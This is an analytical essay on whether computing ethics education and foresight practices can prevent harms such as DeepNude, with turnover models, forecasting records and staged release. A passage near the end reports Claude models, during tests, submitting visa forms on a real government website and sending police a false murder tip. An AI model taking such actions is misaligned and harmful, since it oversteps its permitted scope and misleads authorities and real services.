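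Many ethics courses lack some features of the game. Players made their own mistakes, learned exactly what they had done wrong, and tried again on different problems. The forecasting training that improved accuracy in the tournaments was also short and practical, and it taught a few specific habits. In an ethics module built the same way, students would predict how people used a real piece of software, then learn what happened and which signs they had overlooked.

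*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes another short intervention that did not work as its designers hoped and, if anything, seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise. The paper recommends changing researchers' working environments instead of trying to reform researchers one by one.

### A fair test of foresight

None of these studies measured whether ethics teaching helps researchers think of plausible consequences that nobody has pointed out to them. Confidence, moral reasoning and honest scores are all worth having, but someone could do well on each and still release pix2pix without anticipating a use like DeepNude.

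A fair test could start with doctoral students, who are about to choose projects of their own. Several universities could offer them all the same module, randomly assigning some to take it now and the rest a year later. Meanwhile, the second group would take a technical class of the same length. The test would need about 90 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.42, and about 200 for a d of 0.28. It would need more if whole laboratories were assigned together to keep students from passing the lessons on to colleagues in the other group.

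Six months later, every student would write a short plan for a new project as part of their normal progress review. The instructions would not mention ethics or society. Judges who did not know which students had taken the module would record any effects on people outside the laboratory that the plans mentioned. They would score how plausible and serious those effects were but give no credit for listing more of them, since the psychology students who listed more consequences did not make better decisions.

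Only then would the organisers ask each student directly what the project could do to society. A student who writes nothing at first but answers well when asked knows enough to foresee harm and did not think to look for it. The company researchers who found possible misuses while filling in a template were probably in the same position. If the module improved only the second answer, students would have gained useful knowledge but would still need a form or a colleague to prompt them.

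The organisers could measure conduct by returning after another year and comparing each plan with what the student released. They could check whether the student had changed the design, restricted the code, warned anyone or consulted an outsider. A few students would have foreseen a harm and gone ahead anyway, and the organisers could interview them to find out whether they lacked the authority, time or will to do anything else.

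The same test could also compare teaching with a requirement. Half the students in each group, again chosen by lot, would have to submit a page on their project's social effects before the department approved it. If students who hadn't taken the module then did as well as those who had, that would be evidence that students mainly needed a reason to think about consequences. If students who had taken the module wrote much better pages, that would be the best evidence so far for teaching it.

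## How long ethics teaching alone would take

Even if a trial showed that an ethics module worked, the doctoral students who took it would not run their own laboratories for years. A change in what students learn spreads through research only as fast as new researchers replace those who retire. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay.

### A model of turnover

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that research careers last 30 years, the same number of people enter every year, and nobody leaves early. Suppose also that nobody already in research has had any ethics teaching, but that from now on 80% of entrants have had teaching that works and lasts. After ten years, a third of researchers will have entered since the change, so about 27% of all researchers will have had the teaching.

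The people who direct research matter more, because they decide what to build and release. Suppose they are directors from year 10 to year 30 of their careers. Ten years after the change, none of the directors has had the teaching, because the first taught entrants are only just becoming directors. After 20 years, half of the directors have entered since the change, and 40% have had the teaching. The taught share reaches 80% only after 30 years, when the last directors who entered before the change retire.

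Let *s* be the share of entrants who have had the teaching, *L* the length of a career, *d* the number of years before someone directs research, and *t* the time since the change. The taught share of the whole workforce is then *s* × *t* / *L*. Among directors it is *s* × (*t* − *d*) / (*L* − *d*), for *t* between *d* and *L*.

The next table makes each input a quarter less favourable in turn, to show which matters most.

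| Assumption | Workforce taught after 10 years | Directors taught after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27% | 40% |
| 60% of entrants taught, instead of 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Careers of 37.5 years, instead of 30 | 21% | 29% |
| People direct research from year 12.5, instead of 10 | 27% | 34% |
| A quarter fewer entrants every year from now on | 22% | 34% |

The share of entrants taught and the length of careers matter most, and universities control only the first. Teaching ethics to every entrant would raise the share of directors taught it after 20 years from 40% to 50%, but the share after ten years would still be zero.

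The model's assumption that the effect lasts for a whole career is optimistic, because the confidence of Toronto's students had already slipped between terms.

### How many students get any ethics teaching

The 80% assumption is too high for the United States, where only about 55% of computing programmes require any ethics teaching. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) based that figure on a random sample of 100 programmes, so the true share could be about ten points higher or lower. At 55%, the model gives about 28% of directors after 20 years. The share of students required to study ethics could differ, because each programme counts equally, whether it has 50 students or 2,000.

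Separate ethics courses are less common. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, reviewed 250 programmes in 33 countries and found that only a third required one and 46% offered none. Outside the United States, 62% offered none. They did not count ethics taught inside technical courses, so some students in these programmes may have had modules like Harvard's.

Higher-ranked universities were less likely to offer such a course. Of the 26 American universities in the top 100 of a world ranking for computer science, 14 offered none, compared with five of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200. This matters because about 20% of universities trained 80% of professors with American doctorates, across all subjects, according to Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*. That concentration could also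 help, because teaching ethics to doctoral students at roughly 80 universities would reach most of the country's future professors, whatever they had studied before.

Graduate programmes are no further ahead. Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* reports a survey of administrators at 81 American computing programmes. Nearly three-quarters thought a master's degree should require ethics, but only 46% said theirs did. Some worried about displacing a technical course, and some thought undergraduate courses had already covered the subject. Grace Barkhuff, who led the survey, adds that some teachers resist because they may never have studied ethics themselves. The model leaves out the delay caused by needing people who were not taught ethics to teach it.

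The wait may have begun earlier than the model assumes. Weichert and colleagues describe a 2006 survey by Michael Quinn in which 55% of 50 American universities required an ethics course taught by the computing department, and another 15% required one taught elsewhere. The sample was mostly smaller public universities, so these figures are probably too high for the country. Some people who now direct research must have taken such a course 20 years ago, yet Do and colleagues found no professor who routinely looked for consequences. Supporters of embedded ethics can fairly answer that those were separate courses, which they also consider inadequate. Harvard's first embedded modules date from 2017. A second-year student who took one then would have graduated in 2019 and might have finished a doctorate in about 2025, so the first students taught this way are only now ready to run a laboratory.

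### How long researchers stay

Real careers vary widely in length instead of all lasting 30 years. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing after five years, half after ten, and two-thirds after 19. Those who started in 2010 stopped even sooner. Some of those who stopped had probably moved to companies, where they may still have been doing research.

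Including these departures in the model requires one more assumption, that everyone still publishing after 20 years continues until year 30. Half of all active researchers are then in their first ten years, instead of a third. With 80% of entrants taught, 40% of the workforce would have had the teaching after ten years, instead of 27%. But the share of directors who had been taught would be only slightly higher after 20 years, at 45% instead of 40%, because the people who leave early are mostly junior and are replaced by other junior people. Using the 55% figure as well lowers the directors' share to 31%.

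Professors are also staying longer. Since 1994, American universities have not been allowed to make them retire at a fixed age. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) reports that the share of science and engineering faculty aged 60 or over rose from 12% to 24% between 1995 and 2010. In its simulation, where a post opens only when somebody leaves or the university expands, late retirement cut hiring by about 20%. If careers lasted 40 years in the simple model, only 27% of directors would have had the ethics teaching after 20 years.

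Growth has a small effect in the opposite direction. *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (2018) reports an 11% rise in computer science faculty in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2017. If intake had always grown at that rate, the model's figure would be 43% instead of 40%.

Change at the entry level of universities has been slow to reach the top. Wapman and colleagues found that women's share of engineering faculty rose from 12.5% to 17.1% between 2011 and 2020, mainly because most of the people retiring were men and because of changes in hiring made before 2011. Thomas, Poole and Herbers (2015), in *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, call this lag demographic inertia and warn against relying on time to fix it. In their model, women never reach parity while gaps in hiring, promotion and retention remain. Similarly, if the people who took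 ethics most seriously tended to leave their fields, as Redmon left computer vision, they would remain a smaller share of directors than of students however long universities waited.

### Fewer students in autumn 2026

Ethics teaching can influence research only through people entering the field, and their number is falling. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows American computing enrolment down 12.4% at four-year institutions and 10.4% among graduate students. Graduate enrolment had already dropped 14.0% in autumn 2025, according to the Clearinghouse.

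In the model, if entry fell by 12% once and stayed at that level, the taught share of the workforce after ten years would be 24% instead of 27%, and the taught share of directors after 20 years would be 37% instead of 40%. If entry kept falling by 12% a year for ten years, these shares would be 17% and 28%. A single fall would therefore make little difference, but a long decline would reduce the taught shares about as much as teaching 55% of students instead of 80%.

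Undergraduate numbers are an imperfect guide to how many people go into research, since most computing graduates never do a doctorate. But the number of new computer science doctoral students also fell, by 15% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Doctoral applicants from abroad outnumbered domestic ones by more than four to one. Many of them probably took their first degree outside the United States, so ethics teaching in American undergraduate courses would not reach them.

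The effect will take time to appear, because universities are still awarding degrees to the large classes that entered four or five years ago. Smaller classes may also let departments teach ethics in small discussion groups, as Georgia Tech did before enrolment grew and it moved the course to a large lecture.

### An ageing syllabus

Directors in the model left university between 10 and 30 years ago, or 20 years on average. For the average director in 2026, that was 2006, the year before the first iPhone. Their current projects involve technology that did not exist then, so their course could not have used it as an example.

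The syllabus is also already out of date when students start. IT Brew reports that the professional societies that write the joint guidelines for computing degrees published their latest edition in early 2024, about a decade after the previous one. In the worst case, a new technology appears just after one edition and isn't covered until the next, ten years later. The first students to follow that edition need about four years to graduate and ten more before they direct research, for a total of about 24 years. DeepNude appeared in 2019, about halfway between the last two editions.

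Teachers don't have to wait for guidelines, and a professor can replace a module's example every term. Adding a module to a course is harder. Weichert and colleagues cite a survey of European universities in which 73% of those that taught no ethics blamed lack of time, and the same share blamed lack of staff. Dougherty accepts that theory courses are crowded, but says that every other course has the same problem and that a useful discussion after a proof can take 15 minutes.

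The delay is a good reason to teach habits rather than a list of known harms. Most people will soon know that image tools can make fake nude pictures of real people, but a student who learns to ask what else a tool could do, and how often similar tools have caused trouble, can still use that habit in 20 years.

### What taught juniors can do at once

Supporters of ethics teaching can object that the model counts only directors, although doctoral students do much of the work and can raise concerns in their first week. Students who had studied ethics would reach laboratories quickly. If each laboratory took one new student a year and 55% of them had studied ethics, 91% of laboratories would have at least one after three years.

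For such a student to change a project, the student has to raise a concern and the adviser has to act on it. If students raised concerns in half of the projects that needed it, and advisers acted on half of those concerns, a quarter of the projects would change within a few years of the teaching's introduction. If both fractions were one in five, only 4% would. Nobody has measured either fraction. The accessibility researcher's student spotted things he had missed, so students can help in this way, but several students in the same interviews were relying on their advisers to notice problems.

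Students sometimes put pressure on employers too. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites reports of students questioning companies such as Facebook, Lockheed Martin and Chevron at interviews and career fairs. An employer short of recruits might take notice, but when entry-level jobs are as scarce as the students in that survey described, it can more easily hire somebody else.

### Training people already in post

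Teaching current research directors avoids the wait. The three-hour sessions run by Prégent and Grinbaum would suit a department, and each exercise comes with a guide that gives trainers timings, sample answers and advice on handling disagreements. Another university could therefore run a session without a philosopher who knows the technical subject, whereas Harvard's modules require one. A department with 100 research directors could train all of them in four sessions of 25. Repeating the sessions every few years would keep the examples current.

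The training would take 300 hours of senior researchers' time, or three hours per person, plus preparation, since the trainers expect people to arrive with some knowledge of AI ethics. Even three hours may be too much for some, as lack of time was one reason why many full-time researchers turned down the trial of the impact assessment template. If attendance is optional, the people who come will probably be those who already think about consequences. A funder or university could make it compulsory, but compulsory training can become a formality.

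It is also uncertain what people learn in three hours, since Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure it. Their version for beginners leaves out choosing practical measures, because that would be too much to take in at once.

However, even a weak session could compare well with teaching students, because it would reach directors much earlier. In the original model, people taught as students make up none of the directors for the first ten years and an average of 20% over the next ten, or 10% over the full 20 years. A session that reached every director now, with refreshers to maintain its effect, would match student teaching over those 20 years if it changed what directors do a tenth as much. Over 30 years, it would need to be about 27% as effective, because by then most directors would have been taught as students.

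## How much anyone could foresee

A three-hour ethics session could reach every research director in a department this year, but it would achieve little if nobody can foresee what research will lead to while it is under way. Checklists, review panels and experience would fail for the same reason. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, published the best-known argument for this pessimistic view in 1980.

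### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. He thought this was rarely possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

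Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later everybody could see the problems, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that interest groups form around a technology and obstruct attempts to control it.

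Late control failed with pix2pix. In 2016 the Berkeley team could easily have restricted its code. By 2019 anyone could have a copy. Alberto withdrew DeepNude after four days, but that did not prevent the sites that followed. Early knowledge may have been possible, though, since by 2018 a specialist could have worked out the danger from published research.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it is worth buying without some prediction. A car maker in 1908 who had no idea of air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, or of not monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. If ignorance were total, a developer might as well choose among designs at random.

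Croy himself thinks prediction is a matter of degree. Nobody in 1990 could foresee every effect of the electric car, but they could foresee far more than people in 1908 could about the car, because they already knew a similar technology. He advises developers to pursue several designs when they know little, and to make sure some are easy to correct.

Most computing projects are closer to the electric car. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified the harms in real incidents and found that earlier work had already defined most of them. But earlier lists often came from earlier incidents, so people may not have predicted them all. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of speech generators, argues that no list of harms is ever likely to be complete, because new ones emerge as people learn what a system can do.

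### Preparing for several futures

People who work on responsible innovation, an approach that brings society's needs and concerns into research from the start, answer Collingridge differently, without trying to predict which future will occur. *Forecasting and Responsible Innovation* (Moniz, 2022), a review of a Spanish book on the subject, quotes Jerome Glenn, the inventor of the Futures Wheel, as writing that the purpose of studying the future is "not to know the future but to make better decisions today". Under anticipatory governance, institutions apply the same idea by considering several possible futures with the people affected and changing their plans as they learn more.

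A team that releases an image tool can prepare for misuse without knowing whether or how it will happen. The team might imagine people using the tool for fake nudes, forged evidence, fraud, or nothing worse than bad art. A contact address for victims and a way to switch off the online demonstration would help in the first three cases and take little effort to provide even if the fourth is what happens.

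A rough estimate of a risk can be enough to decide on a safeguard. A safeguard is worth having when the chance of the harm is greater than the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1,000 and would prevent $50,000 of harm. It is worth having if the chance of misuse is above 2%, so the team doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 30%. But if the only safeguard is to abandon a project that would bring the public $40,000 of benefit, the chance has to be above 80%, and early in a project few people could be that sure. Collingridge's pessimism is therefore much more convincing about drastic controls than about cheap ones.

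The book that Moniz reviews describes how the city government of Buenos Aires planned to use large amounts of data about its population before anyone had examined the problems with the technology. The city suspended the project after criticism and conflicts with regulations, and organised public debates about the technology instead. Moniz warns that philosophers and ethicists have led most of the discussion about responsible innovation, which could leave it isolated from other kinds of expertise.

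The approach still needs a standard for how specific foresight should be, and accident law has one. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the law is meant to make people prevent harm they can foresee, without punishing them for harm they could not have foreseen. The kind of harm matters more than its exact form. In an American case from 1949, a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a room with an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the flame and ran back, causing an explosion that killed the worker. The court held the employer liable because anyone could have foreseen a fire, even if nobody could have foreseen that a rat would start it. The paper applies the same reasoning to developers who release AI they know is erratic.

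NeurIPS draws a similar line in its checklist for authors, which *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reproduces. Authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful use. A paper on better image generation should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not, even though the method could help people make deepfakes faster.

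### Harms named, missed and ignored

Image generation provides examples of successful foresight and of two kinds of failure. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) helped establish the method behind many of today's image generators. A network learns to remove random noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The paper includes a broader impact statement, which NeurIPS required that year.

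The statement warned that people could make fake images of prominent figures for political purposes, and that better generators might make fakes harder to detect. Two years later, *DiffusionDB* (2022) analysed what people had asked Stable Diffusion, a public generator of this kind, to draw. Prompts containing "Donald Trump" produced more than 65,000 images, and those containing "Joe Biden" more than 48,000. Some prompts asked for politicians in handcuffs or with Gollum's body. People were therefore using the generator as the statement had predicted, though a count of prompts cannot show whether the images deceived anyone.

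The 2020 statement did not mention sexual images of real people. *DiffusionDB* found that female celebrities also appeared often in prompts, sometimes in a sexual context that could amount to non-consensual pornography. This harm was not hard to foresee, because DeepNude was in the news a year before the paper. The researchers may well have known about the harm, since they wrote that generative models had many well-known malicious uses and gave only one example. But their choice of example matters, because a safeguard for politicians would not protect an ordinary woman whose classmate has her photograph.

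The statement also listed art, photography and music as areas that might benefit, but did not mention that artists might object. In January 2023 three artists sued the company behind Stable Diffusion for training it on their pictures without permission. This would have been much harder to foresee in 2020, because the model in the paper generated images of churches, bedrooms and faces and could not follow written instructions. Even so, the researchers had noted that automated systems collect many training datasets from the internet, but they considered only the biases in that data.

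In one case from 2022, researchers foresaw a harm, but with little practical effect. *Efficient Spatially Sparse Inference for Conditional GANs and Diffusion Models* describes a way to make image generators faster and warns that malicious users could use it to deceive people. The researchers also tested a program that detects fakes. Its average precision, which measures how reliably it ranks fake pictures above real ones, was 97.2% on images from an older kind of generator but only 56.6% and 52.4% on images from two diffusion models. Guessing scores about 50% if half the pictures are fake.

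The 2020 warning about detection had come true, and the 2022 team had measured it. The researchers called for better detectors and attached a licence that set out permitted uses, but a licence would hardly stop someone already willing to commit fraud. Better foresight would have added little here, because they already knew about the danger and needed a stronger safeguard, or a reason to wait for one.

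### The effect of hindsight

All these comparisons start from what later happened, which makes the past look more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who had been told an outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This hindsight bias works against people who missed a harm, because the clues now stand out from everything else those people had to think about.

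Hindsight can also make people who issued warnings look better at foresight than they were. Suppose researchers publish 200 warnings, ten serious harms follow, and someone had predicted eight of them. Foresight looks excellent if we consider only the harms, since 80% were predicted, but only 4% of the warnings came true. Researchers at the time had no way to tell which eight those would be. People may also have prevented some of the other harms by acting on the warnings.

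The same caution applies to claims that a harm was avoidable. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes a database of AI incidents in which harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half the cases. It attributes these harms to failures of imagination or of representation, and says that teams with more varied backgrounds could have avoided many of them. That is plausible, but it was a judgment made after the incidents by people who knew what to look for.

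Evidence from the time is the best protection against hindsight bias. News reports about DeepNude and other teams' warnings about deepfakes show that people in 2020 could have predicted the sexual images. To find similar evidence about the effects on artists, someone would have to search the papers of 2020 without knowing about the lawsuits, or at least count the warnings that came to nothing as carefully as those that came true.

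### What experts expected of AI

Predictions with dates attached avoid most of these problems, and several groups have now collected such predictions about AI. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known.

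Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason for a research team to collect private estimates before discussing them.

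AI researchers also misjudged their own field. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd found that almost every group, himself included, had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow over 18 months, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

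Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of AI's abilities with forecasts of its social effects. Its 421 forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, made predictions about the end of 2025. The table shows their median answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
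| Best score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of computer security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of abilities were mostly close, but the forecast of revenue was about half the true figure and the forecast of public concern was more than three times too high. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had better data on test scores than on AI's effects in the world. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and neither concerns harm, but they suggest that someone can correctly judge what a technology will be able to do and still be wrong about how people will use it or what they will think of it. Another example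 is the old prediction that computers would replace radiologists, the subject of a report linked in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Computers have changed radiologists' work but have not replaced them.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts that matter most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The increases are consistent with AI's rapid progress, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the new estimates are more accurate.

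Accuracy on short-range questions does not show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the great risks of this century were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no record of predicting human-level AI, because it is a single event, and that their answers change substantially with the wording of the question.

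### When machines forecast as well as people

AI systems have become good at forecasting questions that people can score. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and about 20 a year before that. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. In Wilson's comparison, however, four of the ten professionals beat every individual program.

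A program that forecasts well could help a laboratory by putting probabilities, with little effort, on the disasters that a team imagines in a premortem and revising them every week. But typical questions in the spring round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, were how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Past deliveries give a forecaster a good starting point for the first question, and everyone can agree on the answers to both.

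Long-run social effects are different. If someone predicts that image generators will weaken trust in photographs by 2040, it is unclear what would make the prediction correct, or how to separate the generators' effect from that of politics or social media. There is no series of earlier cases to extrapolate from, and the forecaster may have retired before the outcome is known. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection to the ForecastBench result: some of its questions need only a sports database or climate records, whereas clients ask about new situations with little data. The distinction is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells the services of human superforecasters.

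Forecasts can have some value at longer range. A study of about one million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years, found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). But the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Releasing in stages

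Researchers who cannot foresee a harm can still arrange to discover it early enough to respond. A task force of American computing researchers treated foreseeing harms and preparing for unforeseen ones as separate duties. It planned one article on responsibility for harms that people should have foreseen, and another on designing responsibly for harms they did not foresee (Griffin, 2024, *Addressing the Unforeseen Deleterious Impacts of Technology*).

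Staged release puts Collingridge's advice into practice. A team first gives a technology to a small group, or releases a weaker version, then watches how people use it and widens access if nothing serious happens. The NeurIPS checklist suggests a gated release, in which people need approval to use a model, and monitoring for misuse. For the image tool, the team might admit 50 users and record their requests. If several tried to undress people in photographs, the team could block such requests before admitting 5,000.

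OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months. The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT* notes that stronger models soon followed, some of which anyone could download. Staged release helps only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

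OpenAI found more surprises when it monitored how people used its models. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* explains that the company's first detection systems looked mainly for misuse it had anticipated, such as misleading political content and malicious software. Its staff then found people using the models to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, which its risk assessments had emphasized less, and they changed what they looked for. In 2024 the company reported five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and SC Media described their public influence as minimal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams as well as political operations. Political misuse, which the company had prepared for most, was a fairly small harm at first, perhaps partly because of that preparation.

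Monitoring can also reveal faults in the monitor's own work. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models, during tests and internal use, had submitted visa forms on a real government website and sent police a false tip about a murder. In response, the company cut its internal tests off from the live internet, which it could do quickly because it controlled them.

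A university laboratory that publishes its code can neither see what people do with a copy nor take it back. It could run a monitored service instead, but that costs money, and monitoring users' requests raises privacy problems. Counting harms across laboratories is also difficult because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, some definitions of an incident include harm that might have happened and others exclude it.

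Staged release also works best for harms that appear quickly. Nine months is long enough to catch people making fake nudes, but not to learn whether illustrators are losing their livelihoods. Someone would have to check several years later, when the students who did the work have left and the grant has run out. A funder could keep back a small part of each grant to pay for a check five years after publication.
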